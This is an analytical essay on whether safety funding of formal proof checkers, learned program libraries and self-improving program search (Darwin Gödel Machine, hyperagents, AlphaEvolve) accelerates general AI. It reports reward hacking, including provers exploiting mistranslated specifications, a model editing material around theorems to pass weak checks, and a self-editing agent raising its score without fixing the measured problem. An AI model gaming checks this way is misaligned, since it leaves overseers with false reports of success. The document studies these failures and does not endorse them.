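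In each round, the model made 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, and training compared the attempts at the same problem with one another. The weight of an attempt is

(its reward − the average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If 8 of the 32 pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 32 fail, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. A laboratory therefore needs problems that its model can solve some of the time, and it needs harder ones as the model improves.

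The largest DeepSeek prover solved 61.9% of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a collection of formalised competition mathematics, with one attempt per problem, 82.4% with 32 attempts and 88.9% with 8,192. Ren and colleagues also reported proofs for 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam, a hard undergraduate competition. That figure is less certain, because InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, had passed on Lean users' suspicions that the Putnam proofs contained hidden gaps.

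General reasoning helped with formal proof in DeepSeek's design, where the general model supplied the plans. Ren and colleagues did not test whether formal proof also helps general reasoning, but they did compare the two skills on 15 problems from a school competition. DeepSeek-V3 found the answers to eight in ordinary language, and the prover, which was given the answers, proved six of the 15.

Commercial progress since then has been fast. Logical Intelligence, a company that sells formal reasoning tools, claims on its page *Aleph prover* that its system had solved 637 of 672 Putnam problems by December 2025, at an average cost of about $54 per solved problem. The company reported this result itself, but even a much lower score would be far above the one DeepSeek reported in April 2025.

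### Verified code in 2026

Software is closer to what a safety programme would release. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report some of the best results so far in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. They trained openly available Qwen models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Unlike a proof checker, the verifier breaks the specification into separate obligations, such as "this loop ends" or "the output is in order", and tries to prove each one itself, with hints from the programmer. This makes proofs shorter but requires trusting a larger program.

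Ma and colleagues used the verifier's list of failures to solve the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. An honest attempt earns up to one point for the share of obligations it meets, and a complete proof earns two more. A program that passes only because the model altered the specification scores zero or less. A program that instructs the verifier to assume something instead of proving it scores −2 or less, below the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

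| Training of the 35-billion-parameter model | Programs verified on DafnyBench |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| Imitating finished proofs | 53.2% |
| Reward for complete proofs only | 71.0% |
| Reward for partial progress as well | 93.5% |

DafnyBench is a collection of small programs with specifications. On a harder set of problems based on real changes to Python projects, the same model's score rose from 56.3% to 100%. These figures slightly overstate the method's performance, because Ma and colleagues chose the version of each model that scored best on the same problems they used for the reported results.

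The table suggests that a laboratory would value a safety programme's specifications and detailed verifier feedback more than its worked proofs. Imitating the proofs made the model worse, while the specifications and feedback made it much better. The proofs were still useful, since Ma and colleagues used intermediate steps from them to grade a separate model that repaired proofs.

Without this training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 verified 97.6% of the DafnyBench programs and 97.3% of the harder set. A leading company's general model could therefore already do these tasks about as well as a model that had it. Laboratories would need harder specifications to learn much, and a safety programme that wrote them would supply something scarcer.

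### Whether the skill carries over

The amount of spillover depends on whether models trained on proofs also reason better about other things. Ma and colleagues found clear transfer between formal languages. After training on Dafny, their model verified 36.6% of a set of Rust programs, up from 17.2%, although the training included neither Rust nor its verifier. They did not test reasoning outside code. They also asked the model to repair real software and prove its specification, and the share of problems it fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. But that training also rewarded repairs that passed the projects' tests, so the gain cannot be credited to the proofs alone. Without help from a separate proof-repair model, the share rose less, from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no reliable trend.

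Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, a paper from the Chinese company Meituan. They trained a large model to write Lean proofs and compared it with the company's earlier general model on eight tests in ordinary language and code.

| Test | Earlier general model | Prover |
|---|---|---|
| AIME-25 (competition mathematics) | 99.6 | 97.7 |
| HMMT-25 (competition mathematics) | 93.4 | 90.8 |
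| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| AMO-Bench, English (olympiad mathematics) | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| AMO-Bench, Chinese (olympiad mathematics) | 56.8 | 57.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 80.5 | 79.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 82.8 | 81.8 |
| OJBench (programming) | 42.2 | 41.8 |

Six scores fell and two rose, for an average loss of about 0.9 points. Wang and colleagues concluded that formal training had somewhat weakened the model's informal reasoning. However, the experiment was not designed to isolate the effect of the proofs. They mixed in general training data to preserve the model's other skills, and they did not train a matching model without the proofs. The result is evidence against a large, automatic benefit, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

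Other work also suggests that formal proof is a partly separate skill. *MathAdv* (2026) gave models plain-language hints while they wrote Lean proofs. The hints helped two general models from DeepSeek but substantially hurt two specialised provers. In *Lean4Physics* (2025), a prover trained on mathematics solved one formal physics problem that no other model did, but general models typically did better in thermodynamics. If skill in Lean mathematics carries over only partly to Lean physics, there is little reason to expect it to help with tasks like planning a research project. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that formal and informal benchmarks measure different things, so a gain on one does not establish a gain on the other.

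Some evidence points the other way, though the methods only loosely resemble proof training. *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (2025) added examples in formal languages to a small model's training, which raised its reported logical-reasoning scores by 3 to 17 points. The gains were largest when the training and test problems were of the same kind. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned 14 small models on code, on ordinary language, or on half of each. Either code or the mixture gave the best result on 64% of tasks in ordinary language, compared with 50% expected by chance, since these were two of four conditions (the others were ordinary language alone and no fine-tuning).

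The direct evidence is thin and doesn't suggest that training on proofs greatly improves general reasoning. This supports starting with a small value for g, the speed-up to developers' progress, but not zero, because even if general reasoning doesn't improve at all, a model that makes fewer mistakes in the code used to train models saves an AI company's engineers time.

### Dalrymple's case for inviting laboratories in

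David Dalrymple wants AI laboratories to use ARIA's research, although a funder worried about spillover would usually hope they paid it little attention. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, he said that frontier companies were eager for new and difficult tasks to train their next models on. A set of tools and examples, such as verifying a firewall or a cryptographic protocol, could provide some of these tasks. ARIA would release the toolkit as open source so that laboratories could use it "to advance formal reasoning capabilities".

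Models in training often find ways to earn a reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Dalrymple argued that this kind of task makes that much harder than a set of test cases does, because the model has to prove its code correct for every case and a trusted kernel checks the proof. He called the arrangement "a win-win", since models that became better at proving things with the toolkit would also make the toolkit more valuable.

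In the terms of the earlier model, Dalrymple wants uptake (q) to be as high as possible. That makes sense if higher uptake also raises p, the chance that developers build their powerful systems in the safer way. It could raise p by making proofs cheap, since a company is more likely to verify a firewall if that costs a few dollars than if it must hire specialists for a year. But a laboratory could also train a model on the toolkit and sell the improved model without verifying anything.

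The toolkit's design would suit training well. In May 2026 Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, set out a new version of Dalrymple's thesis in which the checker works in parallel and sits close to the language model, perhaps on the same machines. She wants many AI agents to be able to propose and check proofs quickly while they work. Reinforcement learning also needs fast checking. Each round of DeepSeek's training produced 8,192 proofs. If, hypothetically, each check took ten seconds, one machine would need almost 23 hours to check them all. If each took a tenth of a second, it would need under 14 minutes. A rich laboratory can buy more machines, but a faster checker is still useful to anyone who trains on proofs.

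### How models cheat a proof checker

Dalrymple's claim about reward hacking holds for the sorting function that drops repeats. The function passes a weak set of tests, but no valid proof could show that it meets the full specification. But a specification can also be weak. If it omits the clause about how often each number appears, a program that returns an empty list for every input is provably correct. That is also the easiest program to write, so reinforcement learning would probably find it quickly and then reward it every time.

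Rute and Zhu (2025), two members of the Lean users' forum, discussed a miniF2F mathematics problem that somebody had wrongly translated into Lean. DeepSeek's prover had used the error to "prove" it. Zhu suggested that the model might have learned to recognise and exploit such errors during reinforcement learning. If so, the reward taught the model to find mistakes in specifications without reporting them, which is nearly the opposite of what a safety programme needs.

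Models can also exploit the software around the checker. Wang and colleagues saw their model's pass rate on training problems jump around the 80th step. Their system checked that the theorem was unchanged but let the model edit the material around it, and the model had learned to cheat by doing so. Of 1,024 proofs by the cheating model, 999 passed the original checks but only 286 passed a stricter one. After the researchers repaired the reward and resumed training, 499 passed the stricter check.

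Even experts can struggle to tell cheating from skill. Ren and colleagues reported as an unexpected discovery that their small prover had solved 13 Putnam problems that the large one could not, often with an unusual technique for handling the sizes of finite sets. Rute (2025) found this suspicious because the same technique could trigger a bug that made an incomplete proof look complete. He asked DeepSeek to recheck all of its proofs, though he expected the miniF2F score to change by only about one problem.

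Despite these problems, test cases are not a better reward than proof checkers. The holes Wang and colleagues found were in ordinary software, and the team could close them. Ma and colleagues built their audit before training began, so that altering the specification never raised the reward. *ProofGate* proposes separate checks for whether a proof is genuine, whether the formal statement matches the original problem, and whether that statement has any content. A laboratory can fix a checking system once and rely on it for every later problem, but it has to write new tests for each program.

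A wrong specification is harder to repair, because auditing the proof won't reveal it. Ammann accepts this in her thesis, where she writes that trust "concentrates into the specs" as proof search grows. The thesis includes funding for tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Those tools would support Dalrymple's argument more than a faster kernel would. They also meet the strict criterion more easily, because they show people where a specification is wrong without giving a model anything new to practise on.

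Proof checkers need a formal specification, which also limits how much they can help general AI. Engineers can state exactly what a sorting function must do and, with effort, what a firewall must do, but nobody can write a formal specification for a fair summary of a legal dispute or a promising idea for an experiment. If training on proofs does not carry over to such tasks, proof checkers will do little to improve performance on them.

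### The tasks laboratories already have

Laboratories already have many tasks that a computer can mark, so Dalrymple's offer is worth less to them than it would be if such tasks were scarce. Ma and colleagues say that the usual reward for programming comes from running code against tests, and a computer can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. The companies that want formal proofs have also produced their own training problems. Google DeepMind translated 80 million statements without help from a safety programme, and Meituan built a system that turns informal problems into formal ones.

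Dalrymple's own account suggests that safety funding would bring this kind of training forward by only a short time. ARIA had planned to pay for a team to develop the AI that its toolkit needed, but dropped the plan because he expected many of those capabilities to arrive soon anyway. If he is right, much of the training that produces them would probably happen soon anyway too.

The toolkit is likely to be furthest ahead of companies' own work in specifications of real systems, such as a power grid whose controller contains a neural network. Companies have less reason to write these, because each takes expert labour and covers a narrow field. The toolkit would therefore also add more safety there.

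If 90% of developers train on the toolkit, it speeds up their general progress by 0.5%, and the programme is six months ahead of anyone else, then the programme brings dangerous AI forward by less than a day. With a 5% speed-up and a one-year lead, the figure would be about 16 days, two-thirds of the 24 days at which the illustrative grant broke even. Most of the difference comes from the speed-up, g, which a funder could pay to measure. Researchers would train copies of one model with equal amounts of computing, some on proofs and some on ordinary code marked by tests, and then compare them on reasoning tasks that involve neither proofs nor code. The prover studies described above did not make that comparison.

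## Learned program libraries and their use by general AI agents

In library learning, a system stores recurring code as building blocks for later programs. An AI agent can run a stored program as soon as somebody supplies it, whereas a proof checker makes a general model more capable only after a laboratory has trained the model on proofs. Many agents in 2026 use large collections of stored procedures, which developers call skills. There is only patchy evidence that the builders of these collections borrowed from program-synthesis research, even though skills look like an application of it. The evidence that agents reuse much of the code they store for themselves is also patchy.

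### How DreamCoder builds a library

Much of the later work draws on DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020). The system starts with some basic operations and typically one or two hundred small tasks, each defined by a few examples, and repeats three steps.

DreamCoder first searches for programs that solve the tasks. A neural network estimates from a task's examples which building blocks are likely to help. DreamCoder tests the most likely programs first and keeps up to five that work.

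Next, DreamCoder looks for code that the solutions share, which can be hard to see. One program might double every number in a list while another subtracts one from every number. Their text has little in common, but DreamCoder can rewrite both to use the same routine, which applies some operation to each item in a list. Listing all of the about 10<sup>14</sup> ways to rewrite these programs would take centuries, so Ellis and colleagues devised a compact way to represent them that takes minutes.

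Finally, DreamCoder retrains the network. A hundred or so tasks are too few for this, so it also assembles random programs from the enlarged library and uses them to make practice tasks. Half of the training material comes from the practice tasks and half from the real ones. The retrained network then guides the next search, which solves more tasks and so supplies more code for the library.

DreamCoder adds a block only if the block makes everything it has written shorter overall. It looks for the library L that minimises

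length of L + total length of the programs, each rewritten as briefly as L allows.

Ellis and colleagues define a program's length as −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability that the library assigns to the program. Reducing this length by one bit roughly halves the number of candidates that a search has to test.

### From a trillion programs to 121

Suppose there are ten basic operations and the solution to a task is 12 steps long, made of the same six-step routine twice. There are 10<sup>12</sup>, or a trillion, sequences of that length, and a computer that tests a million a second needs about eleven and a half days to try them all. Adding the routine to the library as an eleventh operation shortens the solution to two steps, so there are only 11<sup>2</sup> = 121 sequences of that length to try.

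If all the pieces are equally likely, the original program is about 40 bits long. Storing the routine takes 20 bits and the two-step program takes 7, for a total of 27, so DreamCoder would store the routine. If the routine appeared only once, the total would rise to 44 bits and DreamCoder would leave it out.

The 121 candidates don't include those searched to find the routine itself. If the routine alone solves an easier task, the system can find it among a million candidates in about a second. Without such a task, the system may never find it. Adding the routine to the library also lengthens the search for programs that don't use it. A 12-step program of that kind is now one of 11<sup>12</sup> sequences, about 3.1 trillion. A library therefore helps only when problems have parts in common.

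A learned library can make programs much easier to find. DreamCoder learned to sort lists with a program of five function calls. One of these functions finds the nth largest number in a list, and is itself built from functions DreamCoder learned earlier. Written in the original operations, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find it. Given ten minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards.

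This could matter for general capability because the procedure isn't limited to lists or text. Ellis and colleagues also applied it to drawing, planning block towers and rediscovering physical laws. In principle, a developer could apply it to any stream of problems whose solutions a computer can score, and each solved problem could make the next easier to solve. But all of DreamCoder's tasks had precise solutions that fit in a short program. Ellis and colleagues wrote that common-sense reasoning and natural language would require much more innovation.

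### Adding a language model

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) kept DreamCoder's cycle but had a language model, OpenAI's Codex, propose programs before the slower systematic search began. A separate program, Stitch, did the compression at least a thousand times faster than DreamCoder's own method. Stitch gives its blocks labels like "fn_42", so another language model wrote a readable name and description for each. The table shows the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs.

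| Method | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, with language guidance | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model alone | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model with named library | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Language model and systematic search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO (language model, search and named library) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

LILO has the highest score in every column, but the library accounts for little of its lead. LILO scored less than a point higher than the same system without a library in two fields, and 11 points higher in drawing. Its drawing scores varied so much between runs that the 11-point gain is uncertain. Without the systematic search, giving the language model the library did not help in any field. Without readable names, the model's text-editing score fell even further, to 53.2%.

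The library was much more useful to a search with no language model. When Grand and colleagues froze the libraries and ran the systematic search alone, it solved 22.0% of the text-editing tasks with only the basic operations, 41.6% with DreamCoder's library and 64.3% with LILO's.

A footnote in the DreamCoder paper suggests why. The difficulty of a search is roughly its breadth (the number of plausible choices at each step) raised to the power of its depth (the number of steps). Libraries reduce depth, and neural networks reduce breadth. If a language model guesses well enough to cut the effective breadth to 1.2, it needs about nine attempts to find the 12-step program (1.2<sup>12</sup> ≈ 8.9). A library can hardly improve on that, and an unfamiliar block may make the model's guesses worse. So the fall from a trillion to 121 greatly overstates how much library learning can help AI built on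 a strong language model.

### Voyager and the skills of 2026

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and builds a library of programs. OpenAI's GPT-4 chose a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, and wrote a program for it. The agent's scaffold ran the program and returned any errors for GPT-4 to correct, for up to four rounds. If a second copy of GPT-4 judged the task complete, the scaffold stored the program with a short description. For each new task, the scaffold retrieved the five stored programs whose descriptions best matched the task and showed them to GPT-4.

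Wang and colleagues then put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory. It needed an average of 19 rounds to make a diamond pickaxe with its old library and 36 without it. A compass took 18 rounds with the library and 26 without. AutoGPT, a different agent, failed all 12 attempts at four such tasks on its own, but succeeded in four of 12 with Voyager's library. The samples are small, and the counts exclude the work of building the library, but the results show that stored code can help a general model and that one agent can use code stored by another.

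Voyager stores successful programs whole, without compressing them, and relies on prompting GPT-4 to write generic, reusable functions. Ellis and colleagues had earlier tested a version of DreamCoder that stored whole solutions, and it solved fewer test tasks than the version that compressed them.

The skill libraries of 2025 and 2026 are much larger. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) describes a cycle in which agents generate, store and reuse skills. Its examples include SkillRL, which improves a layered library through reinforcement learning, EvoSkill, which finds new skills by analysing failures, and SkillNet, which organises more than 200,000 skills. A skill may be a program or a set of written instructions. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, contrasts Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines in an agent's memory, with Agent Skill Induction, which adds verified programs to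 the actions an agent can take. Agent Skill Induction is closer to DreamCoder.

### Borrowing, reinvention and who paid

LILO clearly borrows from DreamCoder. In the LILO paper, Grand and colleagues acknowledge "a significant debt to ideas and infrastructure pioneered by Kevin Ellis", DreamCoder's lead author. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, worked on both systems.

Voyager draws much less on DreamCoder. Wang and colleagues cite DreamCoder once in describing their skill library, saying that the generality, interpretability and universality of programs inspired them to store each skill as code. They did not adopt its compression or its method of training a network. They also cite recent projects in which language models wrote programs to control robots, which could have suggested the same idea.

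The connection is more distant for the agents of 2026. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) lists Voyager among the earlier work on reusable knowledge, so a chain of citations leads back to DreamCoder. That shows influence on the literature, but not that the builders of SkillRL or EvoSkill needed program synthesis to think of storing skills. Programmers have kept libraries of functions for decades, and a company that wants its agent to follow a procedure can write it down. Independent invention of the basic idea seems at least as likely as borrowing, though it seems less likely for automatic compression.

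| Work | Acknowledged support |
|---|---|
| DreamCoder | US Air Force and Army research offices; National Science Foundation (NSF); MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab; Google, Microsoft and Amazon |
| LILO | US Air Force and Navy research offices; DARPA; NSF; MIT; MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab; Intel |
| Voyager | Internship at the chip company NVIDIA; a Caltech fellowship |

None of these acknowledgements names an organisation devoted to AI safety. DARPA funds work on assurance through its ANSR programme, but the LILO paper names two other DARPA programmes, ASKEM and Machine Common Sense. The research that reached agent builders was ordinary computer science, funded by defence agencies, science agencies and technology companies.

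### Whether models reuse what they store

A system with a library can score better for reasons other than the library. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) tested this on two mathematical systems with reported gains in accuracy. LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs and stores lemmas, which are small proved results that can be used in larger proofs. TroVE writes Python programs to answer mathematics questions and stores helper functions.

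The researchers first searched the finished solutions for stored items. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 reached the component that writes the final proofs. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions. Searching by name alone raised the count to six. When the researchers reran TroVE on 3,201 questions, it stored 15 functions and reused two of them in a total of three correct answers.

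When the researchers then stopped LEGO-Prover from sharing lemmas between problems, it solved only one fewer problem in a sample of 12. TroVE normally makes 15 attempts at each question, five of them with the library. When the researchers replaced those five with ordinary attempts, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, for example from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory. They suggest the original gains came mainly from retrying failed steps and taking a majority vote among many answers. They also acknowledge that the questions may have offered little to reuse, because Python's standard libraries already cover what the questions have in common.

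The same researchers repeated the test on stronger models about six months later. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) compared LEGO-Prover with a simpler system that has no library, first with equal numbers of attempts and then with equal spending. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the more expensive models were tested on smaller samples of problems.

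| Model | No library | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With the same number of attempts, the two stronger models seem to benefit from the library. But each LEGO-Prover attempt costs about six times as much as one by the simpler system, or 14 times with o3-mini, and the advantage disappears when both systems have the same budget. Among 273 successful proofs, no lemma appeared word for word in more than one. A search for lemmas that the models had copied with changes found some in single proofs, but no sign that the same lemma had helped with several problems.

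This is good evidence against LEGO-Prover and a reason for caution about similar systems, few of which had controlled for compute. It doesn't settle what agents do in 2026, because the o3-mini test used only a tenth of the problems and that model is now far behind the best ones.

More recent results are mixed. Zhang describes a study by Hajimiri and colleagues in which web agents' gains from adding stored knowledge during use could disappear once an ordinary agent was allowed 15 steps instead of ten, at roughly comparable cost. In another study, by Cho and Park, agents did better on tasks where they retrieved a skill than on other tasks, but this made the skills look helpful because agents tended to retrieve them on easier tasks. On those same tasks, the agents did worse than in matching runs with skills switched off. Zhang cautions that even this matched comparison doesn't isolate the effect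 of using a skill, because the agent's behaviour during a run determines which tasks are counted.

Finding the right skill is another obstacle. *SkillRet* (2026) tested search methods on 16,129 public skills and concluded that the problem is "far from solved". *Skill-Use* (2026) separately tests whether eight frontier models recognise when a skill applies, follow it, and leave it alone when it doesn't.

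The strongest figure on the other side comes from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. According to *SkillLearnBench*, LangChain reported that coding agents completed 82% of tasks with skills and 9% without. A company's own test deserves some caution, but a gap that large suggests that the skills contained information the agents lacked. Supplying that information is not library learning in DreamCoder's sense, which requires an agent to compress its own past solutions.

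### What a safety funder's money would have changed

If a safety funder had paid for more library learning in 2018 and DreamCoder had appeared a year earlier, Voyager would probably not have appeared any sooner, because it depended on GPT-4. When GPT-3.5 wrote the code instead, the agent found less than a fifth as many distinct items. Voyager used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 and was published that May, so a skill library followed within about two months of a good enough model. No grant for program synthesis would have made that model available earlier.

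Even under generous assumptions about its influence, DreamCoder brought dangerous AI forward by only about 1.6 days in the net-benefit model. This estimate assumes that 90% of developers use skill libraries, that the libraries speed up their progress by 1%, and that the idea would have taken six months longer to spread without DreamCoder. A funder who only sped up the project, when defence agencies and companies were already paying for it, would be responsible for less. The safety gain from such a grant would also have been small, because the readable libraries were coming anyway.

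A funder who pays to make library learning work for language models should expect high uptake and a larger speed-up to general AI than DreamCoder's. Grand and colleagues thought that extending Stitch's approach to ordinary languages like Python was already feasible, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest training models to build libraries by rewarding compression. If either method led agents to reuse their own code reliably, companies with thousands of overlapping skills would want it immediately. How much sooner the funding would bring this about depends on how far projects like SkillRL have already got.

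Other parts of the work are less useful to companies and more useful to people who inspect the code. In LILO's drawing library, the language model described one function as doubling a length that stayed constant. A person who trusted that description would misunderstand every program that used the function, so a tool that checked descriptions against code would be worth having. Measurements of reuse are also cheap by the standards of AI research, yet Berlot-Attwell and colleagues did not run o3-mini on the full set of problems because of the cost. A safety funder could have paid for that test and learned more about the size of this spillover, though capability researchers would also have learned from the results which methods to abandon.

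## Program search that improves AI systems, including itself

A skill library gives an agent more code to call but doesn't change the human-written scaffold that runs the agent. Program search can rewrite the scaffold too. If the new version is a better programmer than the old one, it can do the next rewrite, which makes the system self-improving. The best-known systems of this kind judge their rewrites by testing them. They are named after an older design that accepted a rewrite only with a proof.

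### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber took inspiration from the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The machine begins with two programs. One does its ordinary work, such as controlling a robot, and need not do it well. The other searches for proofs. It reasons from axioms, which are statements it takes as given. These describe the hardware, the cost of every operation, what the designers know about the surroundings, and the machine's own code. They also define success, for example as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The search pairs possible rewrites with attempted proofs until it has proved one particular statement:

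expected success if the machine switches to the new code now > expected success if it keeps its present code.

The machine then switches. Keeping the present code would have meant continuing the search, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite the machine would have found later. The machine therefore never makes a small improvement that would prevent a larger one. Schmidhuber proves that every switch is the best available, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

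However, the machine can use only rewrites that it can prove are improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to ignore some useful rewrites. A real machine would ignore many more because it would run out of time or memory before finding the proofs.

For AI built on neural networks, the practical difficulty is worse. If a rewrite replaces a sorting routine with a faster one, the machine has to show that the new routine returns the same lists in fewer steps, and both are facts about the code. If a rewrite gives a language model a new tool for running tests, whether the tool helps depends on how the model responds to it, which in turn depends on billions of learned numbers and the tasks users bring. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*,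 consider proving such a benefit impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions, and note that a tool that suits one model may only confuse another. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible version of Schmidhuber's machine until powerful language-model agents arrived, and later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine replaced the proof with testing.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

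The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own scaffold, while the language model inside it stays fixed. The first version was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and an editor that could only show or replace whole files.

The system keeps an archive of every working version and repeats the same steps 80 times. It first picks a parent from the archive at random, with the odds in proportion to

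1/(1 + e<sup>−10(s − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + n),

where s is the parent's share of solved tasks and n is the number of working versions it has already produced. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% and has none gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to try the weaker one.

OpenAI's o1 model then reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out the request by editing its own code. The new version attempts ten coding tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. It then attempts 50 more tasks. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects, the most promising versions attempt another 140.

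The best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first version. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the score more than doubled, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves an editor that could change selected lines, and had learned to try a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. The Polyglot figures in this table come from a sample of 50 tasks, on which the full system scored higher than on the whole benchmark.

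| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Only the fourth row bears on self-improvement. In that version, the agents improved but the editor did not, and the score still rose by 19 points. The full version gained 11 more points on SWE-bench, which is the evidence that better agents were also better at improving agents. That evidence is weaker than it looks because the two versions ran for the same number of rounds but did not have the same budget. A full run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run with the original editor cost about $10,000. When LEGO-Prover was compared at an equal budget, the apparent advantage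 from its library disappeared.

Other people can reuse the resulting scaffold. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the scaffold that had evolved on SWE-bench, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% in the original scaffold. A company could get such a gain by copying published code, but it could not count on one. The scaffold that had evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues also accept that better models may need simpler scaffolds. In a separate experiment, they found that a version could raise its score without fixing the problem the score was meant to measure.

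The money came from the Vector Institute in Toronto, Canadian research programmes, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Futures, and a private donor. Some of the researchers also worked at the company Sakana AI. Others have since extended the approach. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the success of an agent's descendants to guide the search, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools during a task.

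### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the step in which o1 proposed improvements, because people had written the instructions for that step. They had also written those instructions for programming tasks. Getting better at programming should help an agent edit its own code, but getting better at reviewing papers may not.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the improvement procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does the task and the other rewrites both parts. Three of the researchers, including the Darwin Gödel Machine paper's lead author, did the work as interns at Meta.

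In coding, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. They also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted a research paper, scoring 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing AI reviewer. A Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions that people had rewritten for the task scored 0.59, but its difference from the hyperagents was not statistically significant. Without being asked, the hyperagents added a log of which changes had helped and a memory of plans and diagnoses for later versions to use.

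The most informative experiment tested whether gains in the improvement procedure carried over to new kinds of tasks. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze their improvement procedures, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a program to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading score after 50 rounds |
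|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Task-solving part only | 0.10 |
| Improvement procedure only | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63 |

The improvement procedure had clearly learned something useful outside its original tasks. The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting program scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right format. When the researchers started with a good existing grader instead, 200 rounds raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

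Zhang and colleagues also let hyperagents with and without earlier experience keep editing their own procedures for 200 rounds. The experienced ones reached 0.64 and the new ones 0.61, not a significant difference. Experience helped early on, but the new hyperagents had nearly caught up by the end. If the gains had been compounding strongly, the gap should have grown. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. The language models, tasks and scoring all stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

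### AlphaEvolve and FunSearch

Google DeepMind has used program search on the software and hardware that AI runs on. Its AlphaEvolve system needs a person to supply instructions, a starting program, and an evaluator that scores candidates, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). A language model then makes variations on the better programs, the evaluator scores them, and the process repeats (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). An earlier system, FunSearch, used language models in a program search for new mathematics and appeared in *Nature* in January 2024. Six of FunSearch's twelve authors also worked on AlphaEvolve, going by the references in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). Google DeepMind paid for both systems, so it was developing this research itself and did not need a safety programme to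 supply the idea.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses of AlphaEvolve, including scheduling jobs in data centres, designing circuits, and improving the kernels that multiply matrices. A kernel is a small program that does one kind of arithmetic on a chip, and a neural network runs its kernels over and over. Researchers have also applied AlphaEvolve outside AI, using it in 2026 to speed up calculations on encrypted data, which let a computer process private information without being able to read it.

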